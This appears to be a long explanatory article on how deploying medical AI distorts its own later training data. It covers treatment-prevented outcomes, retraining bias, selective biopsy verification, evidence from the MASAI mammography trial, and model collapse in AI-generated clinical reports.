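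### When a correct alarm looks false

A prediction can also lead doctors to prevent the outcome it predicted. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays stable. The record shows a prediction of low blood pressure and no such event, exactly as it would after a false alarm.

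Suppose the model raises alarms for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of them would have the event without extra treatment. Another 40 patients have the event without an alarm. If treatment prevents the event in 30 of those 60, only 30 of the 100 alarms appear correct, and the model's sensitivity appears to be 30 out of 70, or 43%, instead of 60%. A more effective treatment would make the model look even worse.

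*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows how to correct these figures if someone can estimate how many events the alarms prevented. In the example, adding the 30 prevented events to the 30 recorded ones gives the true 60 out of 100. In the paper's simulations, when the model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was about 40% too low and the recorded share of alarms that came true was about 65% too low. The correction removed nearly all of this bias. But it requires a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, which developers usually have to get by comparing treated with untreated patients. They can't test whether they have accounted for every relevant difference between the two groups. Withholding some alarms at random would avoid this problem but raise ethical concerns.

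A developer who takes the recorded figures at face value may retrain the model on them. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a hospital repeatedly replaces a risk score with one fitted to the latest records. In its simplest example, a high predicted risk of influenza leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rarer, and an updated model then predicts a low risk, which makes vaccination seem unnecessary.

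Suppose a patient's risk without treatment is 60%, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough extra care to lower the real risk by half a point. The first model predicts 60%, so the real risk falls to 30%. The second model, trained on that outcome, predicts 30%, so doctors provide less extra care and the real risk rises to 45%. Later predictions alternate above and below 40% as they converge on it.

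A forecast of 40% is accurate only because doctors respond to it by treating patients. The risk without treatment is 60%, so a new doctor who mistook the forecast for that risk would underestimate it by 20 percentage points.

If doctors respond more strongly, the predictions may never settle. Suppose doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 50%, and treatment lowers the risk from 60% to 10%. The first model predicts 60%, so doctors treat. The second predicts 10%, so they don't, and the third predicts 60% again. The predictions keep alternating in this way. Liley and colleagues assume that developers fit each model only to the newest records. Including older records would probably reduce these swings, but the model would then average treated and untreated patients.

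Calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the event occurs, is as hard to interpret as AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting in which either everyone or no one received the treatment before the model was introduced. They prove that if the model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, without any update in between, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A model that helps or harms patients by changing their treatment therefore loses its calibration, so readers can't tell from the loss alone whether patients benefited.

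### How much retraining costs in hospital data

The largest simulation of self-defeating predictions used the records of 130,000 patients from two American hospital systems. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict death or kidney injury in hospital, mainly in intensive care. They use the term "label inversion" for cases where using a model changes the recorded outcome, such as when a correctly flagged patient survives because of the warning. They varied the share of correct warnings that prevented the event, and after each retraining they set the threshold for 90% sensitivity.

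Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, a relative loss of 39%, and AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance roughly stabilised after about one more round. The published version, from 2023, reports a 9% to 39% loss of specificity after one retraining.

The 39% comes from a single update. Averaged over all the updates, specificity was 0.60 when the model had no influence and 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, a relative loss of 20%. When 50% of correct warnings prevented a death, specificity was 0.41, so a tenfold increase in prevention less than doubled the loss.

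Part of the loss may come from another assumption in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, that 1% of the patients the model correctly predicted would survive would instead die of neglect because staff trusted the prediction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die and the model flags 90 of them. Preventing 5% of those deaths changes four or five labels. If the model correctly predicts survival for 500 patients, neglect changes five more labels, and the model gives these five patients low risk scores. To catch 90% of the recorded deaths, developers then have to lower the threshold, which causes many more false alarms.

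One model can also damage the training data of another. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that predicted kidney injury, then used the resulting records to train a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths originally in the records, 404 came soon after a kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings worked, the records contained 185 fewer of these deaths, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. The new model's developers might not know about the first model, which is one reason Vaid recommends, in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

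Measuring how many events a real model prevents is harder. Colacci, Adam and colleagues tried to do this for CHARTwatch, a model that has warned of deterioration on the medical wards of a Toronto hospital since 2020. For their 2025 poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, they surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and checked the patients' charts. Clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Alerts they agreed with tended to be followed by more action.

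The researchers then simulated retraining with a range of values based on what they had seen. In the simulation closest to CHARTwatch, an alert prevented the event in 10% of the patients who would otherwise have had it. They concluded that any single retraining would change the AUC by less than 2%, but that the changes would add up. Five retrainings could therefore lower the AUC by up to about 10%.

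This effect is much smaller than in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, where the AUC fell by 9.5% after one update even though only half as many warnings succeeded. The two studies used different patients and outcomes, and the assumption about neglect may explain some of the gap. The CHARTwatch estimate of how often warnings work is more realistic, but it rests on 100 alerts and on judgements about what would have happened without them. Both studies simulated the retraining.

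Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to remove, before retraining, every patient who had an alert but no event. But if 100 alerts include 30 patients who deteriorated, 10 who were saved because of the alert and 60 false alarms, only those first 30 remain in the training set. The next model would then learn from these records that such patients always deteriorate.

### When the patient's condition stays the same

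An AI can change the diagnosis in a patient's record by influencing the doctor who makes it. Vaid and colleagues argue that diagnostic models are immune to label inversions because treatment can't change what a patient had at the time of the diagnosis, but that reasoning applies only to the patient's condition, not to the recorded diagnosis.

Sühr and colleagues built their model for the case where the true answer for each patient stays fixed but the quality of the human labels depends on the AI people use. They draw a curve with the quality of the AI on the horizontal axis and the quality of the decisions people make with it on the vertical axis, both measured against the truth. The two are equal on the diagonal.

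The analysis assumes that the next model learns its labels perfectly, so it is exactly as accurate as the decisions it was trained on. If an AI is right 70% of the time and doctors using it are right 80% of the time, the curve plotting the doctors' accuracy against the AI's lies above the diagonal, and the next model will be right 80% of the time. If an AI is right 90% of the time but doctors wrongly overrule it so often that they are right only 85% of the time, the curve lies below the diagonal, and the next model drops to 85%. Accuracy stops changing where the curve meets the diagonal, because doctors using the AI are then exactly as accurate as the AI alone.

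A curve can cross the diagonal more than once. Suppose doctors make more accurate decisions than the model when its accuracy is below 75% or between 85% and 95%, but less accurate ones when it is between 75% and 85%. A model that starts at 80% will drift down to 75%, while one that starts at 88% will climb to 95%. Both models will end up stable and in agreement with their doctors.

The diagonal compares the assisted doctors with the AI, not with the same doctors working alone, so the labels can improve in every generation and still be worse than they would have been without any AI. In the NHS mammography experiment, the AI cut readers' detection of the cancers it had missed from 71% to 39%, which is still above the AI's 0%. A model that learned those labels perfectly would catch 39% of such cancers. If readers again moved 45% of the way towards the AI's performance, they would catch about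 57% with the new model, and later generations would approach 71%.

In the prostate grading experiment by Bulten and colleagues, the assisted readers were slightly above the diagonal, because they agreed with the specialists a little more than the AI alone did. This is only one point on the curve for one group of readers, so we can't tell from it how they would do with a better or worse AI.

### An experiment with a known right answer

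Sühr and colleagues wanted to estimate a whole stretch of the curve, so they chose a task for which a computer can find the best answer. In this task, the knapsack problem, a person has 18 items, each with a weight and a value, and tries to pack the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit. The participants were 1,408 people in the UK, who each completed ten problems with three minutes per problem. The researchers excluded 119 of them for reloading the page or using the back button. Some participants worked alone, and others saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average results ranged from 72% to 92% of the maximum value.

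People working alone under the same bonus scheme reached 90.9% of the maximum. Those with the worst model reached 89.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, and those with the best reached 92.6%. The curve was therefore about 17 percentage points above the diagonal for the worst model and almost on it for the best. Sühr and colleagues estimate from this that performance under repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the maximum, even if the first model were much worse than people working alone.

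This is the strongest experimental case that a feedback loop can improve labels. But the improvement over people working alone is only one or two points, and it depends on how little the participants relied on the models. A model that was 20 points better raised their results by only about three points, an adoption weight of roughly 0.16. People who were already good at the task corrected most of a bad model's mistakes, but doctors who followed an AI more closely would correct fewer.

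The screen also showed participants the total value of their own solution and of the model's, so they could submit the better one. Even so, they sometimes submitted a solution worse than the model's. The estimated equilibrium would have been higher if they had always chosen the better of the two. A pathologist who disagrees with the AI about a borderline polyp has no comparable score for the two grades.

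The researchers also never ran the loop. They trained all six models on optimal solutions rather than participants' answers, showed each model to a different group, and joined the six results with straight lines. Models trained on people's answers might make different mistakes, which could be easier or harder to notice. Real training also does not reproduce the quality of its labels exactly. Glickman and Sharot's network, for example, was slightly more accurate than the people who labelled its training data but far more biased.

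A single measure of quality can also hide a change in the threshold from one model to the next. If a new model misses ten more cancers than the last one but raises ten fewer false alarms, its accuracy is the same. Both models would be at the same point on Sühr and colleagues' curve, although the new one would lead to different treatment for 20 patients.

To find out where its doctors are on the curve, a hospital would need the true diagnosis for at least a sample of cases. Sühr and colleagues suggest asking outside experts to verify diagnoses, or following patients up. Follow-up works best when the disease becomes apparent whatever the doctors do, but it works badly for the polyp, because the doctors removed the polyps of the same patients whose grade the AI raised.

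## When the AI decides who gets the confirming test

If an imaging AI largely determines who has a biopsy, an archive of biopsy results can be misleading even when every result is correct. This problem, called selective verification, remains if developers who distrust AI-influenced labels train only on cases with a biopsy. The pathologist examines the tissue itself and may never see the AI's output. That can keep the AI from swaying the diagnosis, but the AI still influences which patients are in the archive.

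Suppose an AI system examines 1,000 lesions on scans, of which 100 are cancers. It flags 150 lesions, including 80 of the cancers, and doctors biopsy only the flagged lesions. Every biopsy result is correct. The hospital records the other 850 lesions as benign, including the 20 cancers that the AI missed. According to the records, there were 80 cancers and the AI found them all, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is 80%.

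If the developers of the next model train it on all 1,000 lesions, 20 cancers will be labeled benign, and the model will learn not to flag lesions like them. If they use only the 150 biopsied lesions, every label will be correct, but the training set will contain no lesions that the first AI judged harmless, so the new model will have to extrapolate to such lesions. A model that reproduced the full set of labels perfectly would find the same 80 cancers. One that missed a fifth of those 80, as the first AI missed a fifth of the real cancers, would find only 64, and its sensitivity calculated from its own records would again be 100%.

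The hospital could check for missed cancers by also biopsying a random tenth of the unflagged lesions. On average, those 85 biopsies would find two of the 20 missed cancers, and multiplying by ten would give the right total. But there is about a one-in-eight chance of finding none, which would put the estimated sensitivity back at 100%, and a similar chance of finding four or more, which would put it at 67% or lower. To find about 20 missed cancers this way, the hospital would need 850 biopsies from a pool of 10,000 lesions, and about 830 of them would find no cancer.

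### Verification bias

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this problem verification bias, and they have had a standard correction for it since 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the bias with 500 hypothetical patients. Imaging looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal imaging, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the biopsied patients alone, imaging detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

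The correction assumes that the biopsied patients in each group are typical of the whole group. About 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal imaging (two thirds) would then have cancer, as would 50 of the 400 with normal imaging (one eighth). Imaging therefore catches 67 of 117 cancers, which lowers the sensitivity estimate to 57%. The specificity estimate rises from 58% to 91%.

The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on a handful of patients. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, it would be 77%, with one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the disease and 10% had the confirming test. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58, which is nearly useless, to 0.86, which is very good.

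Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published work. One study of a test for cervical disease reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. A study of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer found no cancers among younger men with the lowest PSA levels. Cronin and Vickers estimate that there were probably well over 100 cancers in that group, based on a separate trial in which men were biopsied whatever their PSA level.

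The correction also assumes that nothing except the test result affects who has a biopsy. Doctors who biopsy an unflagged lesion usually have a reason, such as a lump they can feel, so estimates based on the cancers they find may overstate how many the AI missed. Choosing patients for biopsy at random avoids this, but it exposes people with no sign of disease to an unnecessary procedure. Whether that is acceptable depends on the disease and the test, since repeating a blood test is a much smaller burden than a needle biopsy of the lung.

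Many studies use a weaker check for patients with negative results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the reference test, an X-ray of the lung's arteries. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. If the weaker check misses disease, the scan looks more accurate than it is. An archive has the same defect if it contains biopsies for flagged lesions and a note of "no change" for the rest.

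### The comparison with predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the best-known mathematical treatment of this kind of loop, models one police officer and two areas. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each area. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which area the officer patrols, and any crime the officer discovers there adds another ball of that colour.

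If a police visit to district A has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime and a visit to district B has an 11% chance, B should get about 52% of the patrols. In the long run it gets practically all of them, because each visit to B adds slightly more recorded crimes on average than a visit to A, which leads to more visits to B. In a simulation based on drug use in Oakland, California, the higher-crime district of two should have had 56.7% of the police and ended up with 100%. Including crimes reported by residents, which enter the records wherever the police are, reduced the error but did not remove it.

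A lesion that nobody biopsies, like a street that nobody patrols, cannot add a positive case to the records. But patients who see a doctor about symptoms can still reveal a cancer, whatever the AI's output was, just as residents can report a crime on a street without patrols.

The policing model's runaway growth carries over less well to diagnosis. That model learns from a count of crimes, which rises with the number of visits. A diagnostic model usually learns what share of similar lesions turned out to be cancer, and doing more biopsies on one kind of lesion doesn't by itself raise that share. If the policing model had divided crimes by visits, it could have learned the 10% and 11% rates, provided the officer kept visiting both areas. A biopsy archive is more likely to have a persistent blind spot than to become increasingly dominated by one type of lesion.

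Ensign and colleagues can repair their model by discarding discovered crimes more often in the area that the police are more likely to visit. Weighting each crime by the inverse of the chance of a visit serves the same purpose. This is why each cancer in the random tenth of unflagged lesions counted as ten in the earlier example. But the method works only if every lesion has some chance of a biopsy. With a strict threshold and no random sample, lesions below the threshold are never biopsied, so they have no results to weight.

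Counts do matter when a model predicts who will later be diagnosed with cancer. ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial, used AI to identify women at high risk of breast cancer after a negative mammogram, and compared MRI with no MRI in 1,315 of them. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, after 27 months, cancers that emerged between screening rounds, had grown beyond 15 mm or had reached the lymph nodes occurred in 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it.

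Choosing women by AI score therefore gave MRI scans to people who benefited from them. But if hospitals adopt the method, women with high scores will have more early cancers on record, partly because they had a more sensitive test. A later risk model trained on those records could overestimate their risk because of the extra testing. Researchers can measure this effect in the trial because some women with equally high scores had no MRI, but a routine programme would have no such comparison group.

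### What interval cancers reveal

Most women who attend breast screening never have a biopsy, so screening programmes depend on follow-up to find missed cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a negative screening result and the next screening round. The largest randomised comparison of interval cancers with and without AI comes from MASAI, a trial in south-west Sweden that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022.

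*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compares mammogram screening with and without AI. In one group, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others. They could see the scores and, on mammograms scoring 8 or more, the AI's marks. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Radiologists always decided whom to recall for further tests, and they recalled only 39% of the women whose mammograms the AI had put in its extra-high-risk category. In the AI group, 15% of recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, so the AI's findings were not the only thing that could lead to a biopsy.

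AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 for standard screening. It produced almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765) and required 44% fewer readings. Radiologists recalled about 2% of the women in each group. If the researchers had counted everyone else as healthy, both kinds of screening would have appeared 100% sensitive.

The final results add the cancers that surfaced later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it succeeded, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, below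 the limit of 1.20. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference of 0.21 per 1,000 in favour of AI had a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

With these cancers included, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

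The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of missed cancers. Some interval cancers were not visible at screening or had not yet developed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 interval cancers and classified only 17% as clear misses, while 41% had been correctly read as negative. Other missed cancers never become interval cancers, because the next screening round finds them. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* found that diagnosis was delayed for 26.6% of women with breast cancer in a Dutch screening programme, and that 62% of those delays involved cancers that one round had missed and the next had found. Randomisation helps with the problem of cancers that could not have been caught at screening, since fast-growing new cancers should be about equally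 common in both groups.

Even so, interval cancers can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in results on screen-detected cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the Transpara version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%) but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). A model trained mainly on cancers that screening had already caught might improve in this way. Another possible explanation is that many of the remaining interval cancers can't be seen on a mammogram.

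Selective verification may also affect how much radiologists trust an AI. In MASAI's first 80,000 participants, AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard screening, and in the whole trial it found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have come to trust the AI more after learning what happened to the women they recalled. Radiologists learn from that feedback which recalls were cancer, but a cancer that they and the AI both missed is discovered months or years later, if at all.

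### Why the trial can't settle overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. The biopsy result is correct, but the patient gains nothing from it. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, published estimates for breast screening range from about 10% to more than 50%, depending on how researchers measure overdiagnosis.

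In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and 11 fewer appeared in the interval afterwards. At face value, that is a net 65 extra cancers. Some would have turned up at the next round and others would have caused symptoms years later, but some might never have mattered. Two years of follow-up can't show how many were of each kind.

The rise in sensitivity doesn't rule out overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection. In the extreme case where all 76 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, excluding them would lower sensitivity to 76% (262 of 344) and remove most of the improvement.

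The problem is clearest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and often cause no symptoms. AI-supported screening found 68 and standard screening found 45, yet Gommers and colleagues report no gain in sensitivity for these cancers. Based on their figures, there were about seven in situ interval cancers with AI and four without, so sensitivity was roughly 91% and 92%. If both groups started with similar numbers of in situ cancers, standard screening must have missed many that were never diagnosed during follow-up.

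Some evidence suggests that many of the extra cancers mattered. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers them a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Each group had three low-grade in situ cancers of the milk ducts, the kind most associated with overdiagnosis. Interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes were also less common with AI (43 against 59). But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, which rose from 67 to 100.

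Longer follow-up could show whether the control group catches up. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists the lack of long-term outcomes among the trial's limitations. But Swedish regions are already introducing AI-supported screening. If women from the control group now have it too, any overdiagnosis it causes will affect both groups and become harder to detect. An overdiagnosed cancer is stored as a biopsy-confirmed cancer, so a model trained on it learns to find more like it.

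### When the biopsy has a threshold too

Like the polyp's grade, a breast cancer's subtype can depend on a chosen threshold. MASAI classified invasive cancers partly by Ki67, a marker of dividing cells. Until early 2023, the local laboratory measured Ki67 in the part of the tumour where it was most common, with cut-offs at 20 and 30. After that, it measured Ki67 across the whole tumour. The same tumour's subtype could therefore depend on when it was tested. This should affect both trial groups about equally, but it could still distort a comparison between screen-detected and interval cancers, because interval cancers came later and more of them would have been measured the new way.

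If the pathologist also works with an AI, selective verification and label contamination can affect the same case. Suppose that five of the 150 biopsied lesions in the first example are borderline, and that pathologists would call them benign when working alone but cancer when using a pathology AI. The archive would then contain 85 biopsy-confirmed cancers instead of 80. The share of the imaging AI's flags that appear correct would rise from 53% to 57%, although neither the scans nor the lesions had changed. The imaging AI's developers would see an apparent improvement in their product and could not tell from the biopsy results that the pathology AI had caused it.

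## What model collapse does and does not imply for diagnosis

In every loop described so far, the scans, slides and recordings come from real patients, although an AI may change the labels or the patients' outcomes, or influence who has a biopsy. Model collapse can occur when a generative model creates the training data itself.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of generative models pollutes the training data of the next generation. In early collapse, a model starts to lose the tails of the original data, its rarest cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

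### How sampling removes a rare finding

Suppose one chest X-ray report in 1,000 mentions a rare finding, and a developer trains a model on 1,000 reports drawn at random. The chance that none of them mentions the finding is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, a model that learns only from those reports has no example of the finding and can't restore it in the reports it writes.

Now suppose the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly and writes 1,000 new reports. The next model learns from those reports and writes 1,000 of its own, and so on. If the original sample counts as the first set of reports, the finding has about a 53% chance of being missing from the second set and about a 73% chance of being missing from the fifth.

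None of these models is biased against the finding. Its average frequency across many chains stays at 1 in 1,000, because it tends to become more common in the chains where it survives. But even a chain where the finding has become more common can later lose it, and then it can't come back. Shumailov and colleagues show that a chain of this kind always ends with identical outputs, so in about one chain in 1,000, every report would end up mentioning the rare finding.

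Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 reports in each set, there would be only about a 4% chance that the fifth set lacked the finding, though a finding ten times rarer would be as likely to disappear as the original finding was with the smaller sets.

Real models also make errors, so the researchers tested the process on a small language model, OPT-125m. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to choosing between 34 equally likely words. Training on real Wikipedia articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained only on generated text, they lost 20 to 28 points of that improvement. When each generation also kept a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. However, perplexity is an average over all the text, so it could stay low while a few rare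 subjects disappeared.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

In these chains, each model's output replaces most or all of the earlier data, whereas archives usually grow. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations using small language models trained on simple children's stories. The error rose over successive generations of models when newly generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also AI-generated.

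The paper also proves a result for linear models, in a setting that resembles an archive of real scans with AI-made labels. The inputs stay the same, and each model supplies new labels for them, with some random noise. If the first model's error is V, the error after n generations is nV when new labels replace old ones. When they are added to the old ones, it is

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

After ten generations, the error is 10V if each batch replaces the earlier data and 1.55V if the batches accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds about 1.64V, however many generations follow. The tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the accumulated archive, so its noise has a tenth of the effect on the model that it would have under replacement, and a hundredth of the effect on the squared error.

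The same arithmetic gives a less reassuring result for bias. Suppose people label the first batch correctly, and each later model adds a shift of one percentage point, in the same direction, to the labels it supplies. After ten batches, the total shift is nine points with replacement and about 1.9 with accumulation. After 100 batches, it is 99 points and about 4.2. Accumulation greatly slows the drift but never stops it, because nobody is adding new labels from outside the loop. Taori and Hashimoto's bound on total drift is finite, but it assumes that people keep labelling a fixed share of the new cases.

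Accumulation also worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, adding the generated faces to the real ones slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The later faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. In a chest X-ray, a comparable detail might be a small nodule or a fine fracture line.

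Researchers still disagree about how well accumulating data protects against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one paper in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another arguing that accumulation only delays it. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a growing archive ends up with so much synthetic data that the final model performs worse than one trained on real data alone.

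*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable without real data, but Jangjoo (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, found that some simple statistical models can avoid it through regularisation, a common technique that discourages extreme parameter values. A single data point from outside the loop may also be enough to prevent collapse. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), this holds even when the amount of machine-generated data is infinitely larger, though the team has yet to test the idea on large neural networks.

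Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues identify several definitions that researchers use, including error that grows without limit and output that shrinks to one or a few types. A model whose error stays limited can still lose rare cases. One outside report might keep a model's output from becoming completely uniform, but it can't supply examples of every rare disease.

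Developers can also change how a model learns. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* of a training method called truncated cross-entropy, which gives less weight to words a model already predicts with great confidence. Models trained this way could be given more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse. In radiology, the most predictable words are often stock phrases such as "no acute findings", so the method might leave more weight for unusual findings, but this is a guess because the tests used general text.

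### An experiment with medical records

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested for collapse in clinical notes, radiology reports and X-ray images, and analysed more than 800,000 synthetic items. They note that 31.5% of US hospitals were already using generative AI in clinical work in 2024.

The researchers trained the first model on human-written text and used it to generate a synthetic dataset. For each later generation, they went back to the original pretrained model and trained it only on the previous generation's output, so any decline came from the data and not from repeatedly training the same model. They added no human-written text after the first generation, and nobody corrected the output.

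In one part of the experiment, the original data were 790 clinical notes containing 656 different medical terms. The first synthetic set contained 464 of these or similar terms, and the fourth contained 222, so nearly half of the loss happened in the first round. The models also became much worse at predicting real notes, with perplexity rising from 17 to 787.

In models trained on 216,307 radiology reports, vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200. By the fourth generation, the sample the researchers examined did not mention a mass, nodule or fracture. With 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients, vocabulary more than tripled because the models added irrelevant words, but terms for the different kinds of glaucoma still fell by 78.5%. A hospital that monitored only vocabulary size would have missed that loss.

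The experiment most relevant to diagnosis used a model that writes reports from chest X-rays. Every generation used the same 9,781 real X-rays, but each generation after the first learned from reports that its predecessor had written. The share of reports that were unique fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" despite a critical abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The later models mostly left out real findings and didn't invent more than before.

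Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the fall in an overall safety score as both 55% and 70%. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) drops from 82% to 30%, while in another the models report it in 95% of images. The researchers identified findings by searching for keywords and checking the preceding 30 characters for a negation. When nearly all reports are the same, the way this search handles a single stock sentence could change a rate from very low to very high. The loss of variety is too large to doubt, but the exact rates for individual diseases are less reliable.

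Two physicians edited 100 AI-generated discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable, without knowing which generation of model had produced each one. They changed 56.8% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65.4% from the next generation and an average of 87.6% from the two after that. So the first model was already poor before any feedback. No later model was trained on the corrected summaries, although in a hospital one might be.

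### Three possible remedies

He and colleagues also compared three ways to limit the damage, using a small language model and radiology reports. A model trained on real reports had a perplexity of about 5.4. After four generations without any real reports, perplexity had risen to 212.

Mixing in real reports helped most. The fourth generation's perplexity was 8.2 with 25% real reports in each training set, 6.8 with 50%, and 6.2 with 75%. Most of the benefit came from the first 25%, although the researchers suggest that medical models may need at least 50% to 75% real data. Perplexity alone can't show how much real data is enough, because a model can predict real reports well and still write monotonous ones. With 25% real reports, the generated text in one comparison used only 43 different words.

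Generating more synthetic reports didn't make up for the missing real data. The researchers increased the number in each generation until it reached 25,000, five times the usual amount, and perplexity rose to 347. The vocabulary was 84 words, slightly larger than the 62 with the usual amount. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had found that a larger all-synthetic dataset slowed the decline in their models but didn't stop it.

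The third remedy was a filter that kept the synthetic reports most similar to real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports. With the share of real reports still at 25%, it increased the vocabulary from 43 words to 93 but barely changed perplexity. The filter may help preserve rare findings because it selects unusual real reports. Choosing synthetic reports by their similarity to real ones would do little for a finding that had already disappeared from them.

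### How close hospitals are to this experiment

Many of these results come from small or old models. Shumailov and colleagues used a language model with 125 million parameters, the same size as Gerstgrasser and colleagues' largest. He and colleagues tested their remedies for text on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and generated X-ray reports with a system built on Llama 2, a 2023 model with seven billion. The newest model they used, Qwen3-8B, learned from only 800 glaucoma notes. Leading language models are far larger and may write much more varied text, but size alone can't restore a finding that is missing from both the new training data and what the model learned before.

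How a model chooses its words also affects how quickly its reports lose variety. The software He and colleagues used to write the radiology reports picked each next word from no more than the 50 most likely candidates and favoured the most likely among them. That makes rare words rarer at every generation, even before sampling removes any by chance. Gerstgrasser and colleagues likewise found that error rose faster when their models favoured likely words more strongly. A hospital's software might use different settings, so its reports might lose variety more slowly or more quickly.

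Replacing all the human-written reports is a more serious limitation. To match the experiment, a hospital would have to discard every human-written report, let an AI write new ones without review, train the next model on those alone and then repeat the process three times. He and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may be more gradual in practice. Yarin Gal, who worked on the Shumailov paper, told the computing magazine CACM (2025) that model collapse was an important consideration but not an imminent disaster.

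A milder version is easier to imagine. Suppose software drafts every report in a radiology department, radiologists sign most drafts unchanged, and a developer trains a new model only on the past year's reports. The hospital still has its older reports, but the new model learns almost entirely from AI-written text. He et al. warn that busy doctors may approve fluent drafts even as the medical content gets worse.

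### Why a diagnostic classifier is different

A diagnostic classifier labels images but doesn't generate them. A later classifier trained on those labels still learns from real images, and patients with a rare disease keep arriving at the same rate whatever the models have learned.

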